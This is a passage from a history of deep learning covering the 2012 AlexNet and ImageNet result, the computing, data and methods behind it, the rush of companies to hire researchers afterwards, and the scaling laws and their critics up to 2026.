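Low-power chips have the best commercial prospects. Modha's group has moved on to NorthPole, which keeps TrueNorth's placement of memory beside the processing circuits but runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. A recent paper listed on Modha's website describes using NorthPole for large language models. Other researchers still favour spikes. In The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), Mihai Petrovici argues that brain-like circuits could make both AI and brain simulations faster and less power-hungry.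 Today's leading AI models, however, run mostly on GPUs and other processors designed for deep learning.

So far, AI seems to have helped brain research more than the large brain projects have helped AI. Mineault writes in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026) that neuroscientists now have better atlases, tools and models partly because they could "ride the wave of advances in artificial intelligence".

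## 2012: the ImageNet result and why it did not come earlier

Deep learning groups measured their progress on public tests, and the ImageNet contest was the one that changed other people's minds. Programs in the contest had to name the object in a photograph. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with a convolutional network later called AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. AlexNet got about 15 percent of the photographs wrong and the runner-up about 26 percent.

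Hardly anything in the network was new in principle. Backpropagation had been famous for 26 years, and Yann LeCun's convolutional networks had been reading cheques since 1996. Researchers still disagree about whether the field had lacked computing power, labelled data, better methods or people willing to try.

### The contest

Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented ImageNet in 2009. They searched the web for pictures of each noun in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the results. By August 2014 the collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

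The annual contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images. PASCAL VOC, the contest on which the organisers modelled it, had 20 categories and 19,737 images that year. Entrants trained their programs on the same pictures, then used them to label a test set without seeing the answers. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. Allowing several guesses was fair because each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed more than one thing, such as a dog on a sofa. The entries finished in the same order when the organisers counted only the first guess.

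| Year | Winner | Errors | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% | Hand-designed features, support vector machine |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Hand-designed features, support vector machine |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | Convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Convolutional network |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | Convolutional network |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | Convolutional network |
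| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | Convolutional network |

The last two figures come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate at about 5 percent. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017.

For the systems that won in 2010 and 2011, engineers wrote formulas to measure features such as the direction of edges in many small patches of a picture. The program combined these measurements into a long list of numbers, and support vector machines learned to tell the categories apart from those lists. This approach seemed to have stalled, since the best such system in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 percent, slightly higher than the 2011 winner's. The two years' rates are not exactly comparable, because the organisers had replaced some of the categories.

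The 15.3 percent error rate often given for AlexNet came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all of ImageNet, some 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave an error rate of 16.4 percent, and a single such network gave 18.2 percent. The runner-up had also averaged several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is 16.4 percent against the runner-up's 26.2. The test set was large enough to rule out luck. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9 percent confidence intervals of 16.0 to 16.8 percent for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7 percent for the runner-up.

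### How AlexNet worked

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The network took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input. The first layer slid 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across the image in steps of four pixels. The next four layers combined the results into larger patterns, and the last three turned those into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network had about 650,000 units and 60 million weights.

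Krizhevsky trained the network on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold for playing video games. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so each held half of the filters, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. After training, the first-layer filters responded to edges at various angles and to patches of colour, although nobody had programmed them to. In every run, the filters on one card mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly detected it.

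Krizhevsky and colleagues thought the most important of the network's unusual features was its "rectified" unit. It outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(z) = max(0, z)

A rectified linear unit has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive sum, so corrections pass back through it at full strength, whereas they shrank on the flat parts of the older S-shaped curves. For a negative sum the slope is 0 and the unit learns nothing from that example, but with many examples, most units have a positive sum for some of them. Vinod Nair and Hinton had used these units in 2010.

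The other difficulty was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. AlexNet had 60 million weights, or 50 for every training image. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so all the labels together provided about 12 million bits to determine those weights.

Krizhevsky and colleagues had two main remedies. One was to vary the pictures. They stored each image at 256 by 256 pixels and cut a 224-by-224 piece from a random position, sometimes flipping it left to right. With 32 positions in each direction and two orientations, this gave 2,048 very similar versions of each photograph. They also shifted the colours slightly, because an object is still the same object in different light.

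The other remedy, "dropout", was new that year. For each training image, the program gave each unit in the first two fully connected layers a 50% chance of being switched off. This kept units from depending on particular other units, so each had to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, all the units stayed on, and the program halved their outputs to compensate. Suppose two units give outputs of 4 and 2, and both feed another unit with a weight of 1. During training, that unit receives 6, 4, 2 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 3. After training, it receives 2 + 1 = 3.

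### Which parts mattered

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of the components by leaving them out, or by comparing them with simpler alternatives.

| Component | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified units | A small test network learned six times faster |
| Two cards, with twice as many convolutional filters | 1.2 points fewer errors |
| Normalisation, which made neighbouring filters compete | 1.2 points fewer errors |
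| Overlapping regions when summarising a layer's output | 0.3 points fewer errors |
| Averaging over ten pieces of each test image | 1.3 points fewer errors |
| Averaging five networks | 1.8 points fewer errors |
| Dropout | No figure, but "substantial overfitting" without it |
| Shifted and flipped images | No figure, but "substantial overfitting" without them |

Each measured gain was much smaller than the lead of almost ten points. If the effects add up, a single network trained on one graphics card, without normalisation, overlapping pooling or averaging, would have had an error rate of about 22 percent and still won by about four points. The lead therefore came mostly from using a large convolutional network and from the methods that made it possible to train one.

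Depth mattered too. Each convolutional layer held a small share of the weights, yet removing any of the middle ones raised the first-guess error rate by about two percentage points. The individual techniques were easier to replace. Later networks omitted the normalisation step, and within five years newer techniques had made dropout less important.

Krizhevsky and colleagues left out pretraining to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it would help. The Canadian revival had started with layer-by-layer pretraining in 2006, but its greatest success did not use it. This agreed with the Swiss result of 2010, in which plain backpropagation had done as well on digits.

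### Seven hundred years on a 1988 machine

AlexNet's layer sizes give an estimate of how much arithmetic it needed, because the number of multiplications in a layer is the number of units times the inputs per unit.

| Layer | Units | Inputs per unit | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 290,400 | 363 | 105 million |
| Second | 186,624 | 1,200 | 224 million |
| Third | 64,896 | 2,304 | 150 million |
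| Fourth | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112 million |
| Fifth | 43,264 | 1,728 | 75 million |
| Three fully connected | 9,192 | 9,216 or 4,096 | 59 million |

The network does about 0.72 billion multiply-adds to process one image. The convolutional layers hold less than 4 percent of the weights but account for 92 percent of this computation, because they apply the same filters across the whole image.

Training takes roughly three times as much. The backward pass needs two more multiplications for every connection, one to send the correction back to the earlier unit and one to find the slope for the weight. The network went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the whole job took

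0.72 billion × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 2.3 × 10^17 multiplications.

The simulators in DARPA's 1988 study typically managed 10 million multiplications a second. At that speed, training AlexNet once would have taken about 740 years. The Sun workstation that trained LeCun's 1989 digit network was slower still. Training took three days, which works out at only about 120,000 multiplications a second. At that rate, AlexNet would have taken some 60,000 years.

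Krizhevsky trained the network on two graphics cards in five to six days, at about half a trillion multiplications a second. DARPA's hardware panel had expected machines twice as fast by about 1994. If the panel had been right, researchers with access to such a machine could have trained a network of this size eighteen years earlier, in less than three days.

At the manufacturer's stated speeds, four CNAPS chips, a special-purpose design from 1991, would have taken a little over two years to train AlexNet. But they could hold only about one megabyte of weights, and AlexNet needed 120. About 460 chips could have held the weights and, if they had shared the work perfectly, finished training in about a week. No real system shares work that well, and the estimate ignores memory for everything except the weights. Still, it suggests that the obstacle in the 1990s was the price of computing rather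 than a physical limit. Nobody was going to buy 460 chips to test an idea that most of the field had abandoned, whereas a student could buy the two game cards used in 2012.

Patrick Winston, who worked on AI at MIT for decades, thought the main reason for the delay was a lack of computing power. He told Wenz (2017), in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, that there were "no impressive results until computers grew up". That is too sweeping, because neural networks were already reading cheques and detecting fraud in the 1990s, but it fits work on large photographs well.

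AlexNet's rivals could use GPUs too. In 2011 a University of Amsterdam team used one to train its support vector machine, and won the part of the contest that required programs to locate the object as well as name it. Faster hardware helped both approaches, so it can't by itself explain why neural networks pulled so far ahead. They did so because they could use much more computation to improve their accuracy. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

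The computing used to train notable systems also began growing faster at about this time. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it had doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards. A 2018 OpenAI analysis of the largest training runs after 2012 had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. The figures differ mainly because the two groups chose different systems and years. Both rates are far faster than chips were improving, so most of the acceleration came from people buying more chips and running them for longer. They did that because they had seen the networks succeed, so although the growth before 2010 helps to explain AlexNet, much of the later growth was a consequence of it.

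### Labelled photographs

The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes the problems of deep networks in the 1980s to their need for far more labelled examples and computation. It gives data more credit than computation, calling Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

Until shortly before ImageNet, labelled photograph collections contained tens of thousands of images at most. A network with 60 million weights would have memorised a collection that size. Nobody could have made ImageNet in 1989, because there was no web to search for photographs and no online workforce to label them. The contest's training images, stored uncompressed at 256 by 256 pixels, would have taken up about 236 gigabytes, thousands of times the capacity of an ordinary hard disk of that time.

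AlexNet also benefited more than its competitors from larger datasets. On a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images, AlexNet with one extra layer had an error rate of 40.9 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for the best published alternative. The two results used different splits of the data, but that matters little with so many images. LeCun and colleagues had predicted in 1998 that the advantage of neural networks would grow with the size of the training set.

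The data does not explain the delay from 2010 to 2012. Everyone had access to the 1.2 million images from the first contest, and support vector machines won the first two. When Krizhevsky and colleagues later tried their network on the 2010 test, with the same images, it made 17.0 percent errors, compared with 28.2 percent for that year's winner. In speech recognition, a deep network had already cut Microsoft's word errors by almost a third in 2011, without ImageNet.

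### The 1989 digit network, rerun in 2022

If the methods of the 1980s lacked only faster computers and more data, modern methods should add little to an old network. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had helped to run the ImageNet contest, tested this in 2022 by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 digit-recognition network, which had 9,760 weights. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days for the original.

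The original images were lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size and used the same number of them. The rebuilt network misclassified 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. Karpathy then added later inventions one after another.

| Version | Training images | Test digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 7,291 | 87 |
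| And a modern rule for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 72 |
| And shifted copies of the images | 7,291 | 43 |
| And dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| Modern methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

For this network, better methods cut the errors by 60 percent with no extra data, while the old methods cut them by only a third, even with nearly seven times as much data and more passes through it. The improved version took about four times as long to train, which would have been 12 days on the 1989 workstation, so it would not have required a faster computer.

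The largest single improvement came from shifting the images by a pixel, which makes more training examples out of the existing ones. LeCun's group was doing something similar by 1998. Karpathy found that once these changes were in place, further ideas hardly helped the 1989 network, and he concluded that the next gains would require a larger network and therefore a more powerful computer. These were single runs, so differences of a few misread digits may be due to chance. Reading digits is also much easier than recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

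On its own, replacing the old activation function with rectified units made no substantial difference to the small network, but Krizhevsky and colleagues considered rectified units their most important improvement in AlexNet. A researcher who had tried them on digits in 1989 might well have seen no benefit and abandoned them.

### How fast methods have improved

Economists of AI have tried to measure the value of better methods by how much less computing is needed each year to reach the same accuracy. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that a network could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training computation, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied a wider set of image networks and estimated that it had halved every nine months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the requirement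 had halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They also concluded that the increase in computing had contributed even more to progress than better methods had.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned in 2025 what such averages mean. Estimates like Ho's implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient in eleven years. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main inventions of those years from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that all the inventions that work equally well at any size together gave less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. The largest was the switch from long short-term memory to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer would have had little advantage on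 a small computer.

Computing and methods are therefore not entirely separate explanations for the delay. If some good methods only help in large networks, people with small computers can't tell which methods are good. The digit experiment suggests the same for rectified units, though not for dropout, which helped even there. These studies cover the years after 2012 and mostly concern language, so they are indirect evidence about the 1980s. But they suggest how capable people could have had most of the parts for twenty years without knowing how to put them together.

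### The hardware lottery

Computing power may also have decided which ideas researchers took seriously. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which succeeded only after suitable hardware and software became available.

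The argument starts from the economics that made the neural-network chips of the 1990s fail. Developing a new chip still costs $30 million to $80 million. General-purpose processors carry out long sequences of varied instructions and fetch data through a narrow channel to memory, which suits rule-based programs. A neural network repeats one simple operation millions of times on different numbers, so these processors spend much of their time waiting for data when they run one. Symbolic AI also had LISP and Prolog, languages designed for logic, while people building neural networks had to write most of the code themselves. Then the games industry happened to produce cheap GPUs, which suited networks much better.

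Hooker illustrates the difference with a network that Google trained on 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to recognise cats and other things. A year later, another group did the same job with a few graphics cards.

Hooker's account convincingly explains why the field moved when it did, but it is less accurate about the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker lists several unusual machines of that period as built for logic programming, but one of them, the Ring Array Processor, was designed for neural networks, as were the chips that Intel and Adaptive Solutions sold. So the hardware existed, but as Hooker also says, it lacked a consumer market to make it cheap.

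"Lottery" may also overstate the role of luck. The Swiss group had found that a graphics card was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. At that ratio, Krizhevsky could have replaced his two cards with 80 processors, given software to coordinate them. A doctoral student could not easily get 80 processors in 2012, but Google was already using far more. Without video games, a large company would probably have produced something like AlexNet a few years later, so the accident of cheap graphics cards affected who did it first more than whether anyone did it.

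Hooker concedes that such questions are hard to settle because nobody can rerun history with different machines. Capsule networks provide better evidence, from the present. Hinton helped develop this design in 2017 to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, and it runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips tuned for deep learning. Capsule networks may be no better than convolutional ones, but researchers are less likely to find out if every experiment is slow. Neural networks now have the kind of hardware advantage that symbolic AI once had over them.

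### Why the sceptics gave way

By 2010 the images, the graphics cards and most of the methods were available, but nobody won the ImageNet contest with a neural network until 2012. This was partly because image recognition researchers did not believe in neural networks, and the researchers who did believe in them mostly worked on smaller problems.

According to the 2017 reprint, the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. This is another rejection story from the rejected side, since Hinton and LeCun were old allies, but here a sceptic confirms the attitude. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, acknowledged that neither he nor the field's mainstream had expected neural networks to compete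 with hand-designed features. Vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy, and Malik told Hinton that convincing them would take results on the real-world datasets they used themselves.

Cardon and colleagues place this episode in a much longer conflict. In their history, symbolic researchers mocked and ostracised neural-network researchers, who then used large datasets and fast computers to revive the learning machines of the 1940s and 1950s under the name of AI. The division also appears in citation patterns. When Cardon and colleagues mapped the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, a community-detection program split these authors into two compact groups.

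The account explains why so few people were ready to try neural networks in 2012 and why the winners felt vindicated, but it fits the contest itself less well. AlexNet beat other systems that learned from examples, not symbolic AI. The other entrants used support vector machines and disagreed with Hinton mainly about whether people or the network should design the features. Cardon and colleagues could fairly reply that hand-designed features are a remnant of the old habit of writing human knowledge into the program. But a ten-point lead still needs a technical explanation, and they give the same one as everyone else, which is more data and more computing power.

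Sceptics had little room to dismiss the result, because they had accepted the contest's data and scoring before they knew who would win. They could not say that the Toronto group had picked easy pictures, as critics could have said of Rosenblatt's squares in 1958. *Academic competitions* (2023) reasonably describes the contest as a catalyst and a solid test bed for the inventions rather than their source.

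A shared test could change minds only if it was hard, the sceptics respected it, and one side won by a lot. DARPA had ordered side-by-side comparisons after 1988, but on the speech problems they mostly ended in a tie. On MNIST, the best neural networks and the best support vector machine were also about equal. PASCAL VOC had been running since 2005, but it had too few images to train a large network.

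The results did not end the argument immediately. When the organisers presented them at a workshop in Florence in October 2012, people were impressed but asked whether the success would carry over to other tasks, whether anyone else could reproduce it, and what guaranteed that training would not get stuck in a poor solution. Olazaran's theory about the 1960s, that scientists can always reinterpret a result, predicts these objections well, but not how quickly the objections stopped. The doubts were specific enough to test, and Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their code, so the sceptics could check the results in their own laboratories.

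Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley, including Malik, soon adapted AlexNet to find and outline several objects in one picture, and beat the existing methods on PASCAL VOC, an older test created by vision researchers. The third question, whether training would get stuck, never received a full theoretical answer, but people stopped worrying about it because training kept working.

Twenty-four teams entered the 2013 ImageNet contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. The Amsterdam group still won the new object-detection task with hand-designed features, but it used a convolutional network to rescore the results. By 2014, all the top contestants relied heavily on convolutional networks.

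## 2012 to 2021: companies buy researchers and build on the results

Companies reacted to AlexNet even faster than vision researchers did. Days after the paper came out, Kai Yu of the Chinese search company Baidu emailed Hinton. A Baidu vice president then offered $12 million to hire Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever for a few years. Yu was well placed to judge the result because he had worked on the NEC system that won the first ImageNet contest with hand-designed features.

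According to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), Hinton then asked Baidu whether he could seek other offers, and Baidu agreed. He expected companies to pay far more for a business than for three new employees, so he and his students founded DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans for any. They auctioned it by email in December 2012 from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, where the NIPS conference was taking place.

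Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up, took part in the auction. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out, and Microsoft gave up at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, or almost $15 million per person. Neither had reached its limit, but Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google because he cared more about where he would work than about the final price. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) also gives the $44 million figure.

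### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Google wins the auction for DNNresearch |
| January 2013 | Baidu announces an Institute of Deep Learning |
| September 2013 | Facebook forms a deep learning group |
| December 2013 | Facebook hires Yann LeCun to run a new AI laboratory |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| May 2014 | Baidu hires Andrew Ng to lead its research and opens a laboratory in Silicon Valley |
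| September 2014 | Nvidia releases cuDNN, a free library of neural-network routines for its GPUs |

Braun (2014) dates Google's purchase of DNNresearch to March 2013, when Google announced it, and adds that Amazon set up a machine-learning laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Google's work on deep learning began earlier than the table suggests, with its own project in 2011.

Google did not disclose what it paid for DeepMind. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a news agency report, put the price at $400 million to $500 million. A Guardian article linked by CBMM (2014), a research centre with DeepMind as an industrial partner, gave £400 million, or about $660 million at the time.

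Google was mainly buying people. Yoshua Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still students, and that DeepMind employed about a dozen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). Even the lowest reported price for DeepMind works out to $33 million per expert. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, compared the experts' salaries to those of first-year quarterbacks in American football. Bengio stayed at the University of Montreal, saying that earning ten times more would not make him happier, and planned to increase his graduate students from four to 15.

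### How much of the spending followed results

The DNNresearch auction followed measured successes in speech and image recognition, one of which was already in a product. According to Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, Google announced in May 2015 that its speech recognition error rate had dropped to 8 percent, from 23 percent two years earlier. Google was reporting on its own system, but Microsoft's 2011 result had already shown a large improvement on a standard test.

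Search and translation came next. In 2015 Google disclosed that RankBrain, a system that learns from past searches, was helping to rank results, especially for queries nobody had typed before. In 2016 Google began replacing its translation system with a neural network. Human judges found that the new system made about 60 percent fewer errors than the old one on simple sentences in several languages.

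The gains in advertising are harder to check, because companies seldom published them. When LeCun joined Facebook, he said that AI could help rank posts and choose ads, according to Inquirer's *Facebook seeks to get smarter with big data*. Google took in more than $40 billion from advertising in 2012, so a network that raised this by 1 percent would have added over $400 million a year, about nine times the price of DNNresearch.

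DeepMind was a more speculative purchase. It had not released a product, and its best-known result was a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and beat an expert at three of them. According to *AI Winter Sets In*, an article in an AI newsletter, the laboratory had cost Google's parent company $570 million as of 2018. DeepMind later produced important science, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but Google could not have known that it would when it bought the laboratory in 2014.

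Facebook's laboratory had both kinds of purpose. Lever (2013) reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* that the company wanted to use its huge store of data. In his own announcement, which Drobnis (2013) reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, LeCun described an "ambitious, long-term goal" of major advances in AI.

In 2015, technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals, four times as much as in 2010, according to *Million-dollar babies* (2016). That total covers AI of all kinds and is little evidence of how many of the companies they bought had working products. Scientists' use of deep learning as a research tool is better evidence of real demand, because they had no stake in the industry. Bianchini and colleagues found that this use grew exponentially across all fields, including the health sciences.

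### Nvidia follows its customers

Researchers were using Nvidia's graphics cards before the company made AI central to its business. After 2014 Nvidia designed products for researchers, including a $129,000 computer with eight GPUs in 2016 and a chip with special circuits for the multiplications in neural networks in 2017. Its sales to data centres rose from about $340 million in the year to January 2016 to almost $3 billion in the year to January 2020.

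Not all of that was for AI. Video games still brought in $5.5 billion, and they gave Nvidia the mass market that the neural-network chips of the 1990s had lacked. Google, an Nvidia customer, also became a competitor in 2015, when it began using its own neural-network chip. Nvidia now accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

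### Researchers and computing move to industry

Industry's share of AI research had been growing before 2012, but it grew much faster afterwards.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs who went into industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an author from industry | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
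| Leading results on 20 tests that involved industry | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Papers shifted toward industry much less than large models did, probably because academics can still write papers without thousands of GPUs. In 2021 the average image-recognition network from industry was 29 times the size of the average academic one. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) also reports that papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as others. Some of that difference may be because the companies were famous or had hired people whose work was already well cited.

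Professors also took jobs in industry. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that 221 at North American universities did so between 2004 and 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that annual departures fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019. The losses were small compared with the whole profession, but they may have done disproportionate harm. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who collected the figures, found that students at the affected universities later started fewer and less successful AI companies, especially in deep learning. Their sample included only 177 start-ups, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

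Companies offered researchers computing power as well as money. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, recalled offering Hinton the chance to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Universities had written the first popular deep learning software, Theano and Caffe, but *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) notes that Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch had overtaken both. The companies gave these programs away, which helped academics and meant that students joined the companies already trained on them.

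Hiring was also only part of the change. *The Future of Computing Research* (2016) found that two new computing PhDs went into industry for every one who went into academia, but attributed the ratio largely to a decline in the number choosing academia. Industry's share of new AI PhDs peaked at 77 percent in 2022 and fell to about 63 percent by 2024, according to Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026). Even so, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and universities alone produced one.

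### Researchers who had built careers on other methods

Many machine-learning researchers had spent the 2000s on the methods that deep learning displaced. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) followed 5,359 people who published at either of the field's two main conferences between 2003 and 2012. Bao and Li scored how closely each person's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100, and ranked the papers by citations against others from the same conference and year.

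Before 2013, sticking to familiar subjects made no measurable difference to researchers' citation rank. Afterwards, each additional 10 points of similarity between new and earlier work was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points, although researchers who stuck to their subjects still published more papers. Citation rank improved most for those whose new work overlapped by 25 to 50 percent with their earlier work, which suggests that it helped to take up deep learning while keeping some earlier subjects.

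The effect is modest, and the full statistical model explains only about 3 percent of the variation in citation rank. People who stopped publishing at the two conferences drop out of the data, and they may have been affected most. Citations also depend on what is fashionable, so a lower rank does not mean the work got worse.

Bao and Li also found that success in one year predicted less success in the next, and suggested that influence passed to new people. That finding is less convincing, because they compared researchers with their own averages, and an unusually good year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway. The study also doesn't imply that persistence is generally a mistake, since Hinton had persisted for four decades when the field moved towards his approach in 2012.

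### Scaling laws

Companies now had researchers who could build large networks, but it was not obvious how large a network was worth paying for. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory trained networks for translation, speech, images and text, and found that errors fell along smooth, predictable curves as the training data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, a laboratory founded in 2015, published similar curves for language models that also covered network size and the amount of computing.

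A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that, if the developers divide the computing well between a larger network and more training,

L = (C₀ / C)^α

where C is the computing used in training, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. This is a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by the same proportion. Here the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.05 = 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. If it starts at 3, it falls to 2.67, and the typical probability of the right word, e^−L, rises from 5.0 to 6.9 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computing.

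That return looks poor, but it was predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train several small models and extrapolate from them to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Craig Fields of DARPA could not make such an estimate in 1988.

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Kaplan's curves could predict a larger model's loss, but not whether a lower loss would be useful or which abilities would appear, so spending on the next model was still a bet, though a better-informed one. The spending had already begun before the law was published. OpenAI, originally a non-profit, had set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 to raise money for computing and staff, and Microsoft invested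 $1 billion in it that July.

### The 2022 revision

Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra computing into larger networks. With ten times the computing, a laboratory should make the network about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted the loss with

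L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first term is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The other two are the penalties for a network that is too small and for too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher.

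| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for too little text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Loss from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test, including an exam covering 57 subjects, where it got 67.6 percent right and Gopher got 60.0. The industry had been building networks that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Other researchers later found errors in the published constants, but under their corrected formula it is still best to increase network size and training text in similar proportion.

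The revision made text the scarce resource. Some leading researchers say the supply of good human writing has already run out, while Stanford HAI cites one set of projections that it will run out between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded partly by choosing text more carefully. OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion weights, matches Grok 4 on several tests, although Grok 4 is nearly 90 times larger. Since 2024, laboratories have also used much more computing for training after the text-prediction stage and for letting models work longer on each answer. The original law covers neither use, so it no longer fully predicts what additional computing will achieve.

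### Gary Marcus's ten concerns

Critics were already arguing that deep learning was nearing its limits before the scaling laws were published. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten concerns and suggested that the approach "may well be approaching a wall". Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wanted to combine deep learning with other methods, including symbolic ones, rather than abandon it. He had also co-founded a start-up that looked for alternatives.

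Marcus's clearest argument came from a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied many even numbers they had never seen but got every odd one wrong, for example turning 15 into 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output was always 0 during training, and the networks never learned to make it 1. A person would guess that the rule was to copy. He concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but fail outside the range those examples cover.

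Marcus's diagnosis explains many failures, but it was a poor guide to how far the method could go. Training on much of the web brought a vast number of questions within the range of the examples. Marcus doubted that training without human labels, which is how language models learn most of what they know, would solve the problems he listed, but it largely solved several of them.

| Concern | Marcus's example | Since then |
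|---|---|---|
| Learning takes too many examples | People can use a new word after hearing one definition | Training takes even more text, but GPT-3 could use made-up words after one definition |
| Skills do not transfer | A program for the game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle | One model can translate, write programs and prove theorems |
| Networks lack common sense | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Chatbots answer such questions easily |
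| Networks are easy to fool | A network took defaced stop signs for speed limits | Attackers can still fool the best models |
| Nobody can see how they decide | Millions of weights have no readable labels | Researchers can trace some of the workings, but far from all |

### Forecasts of a winter

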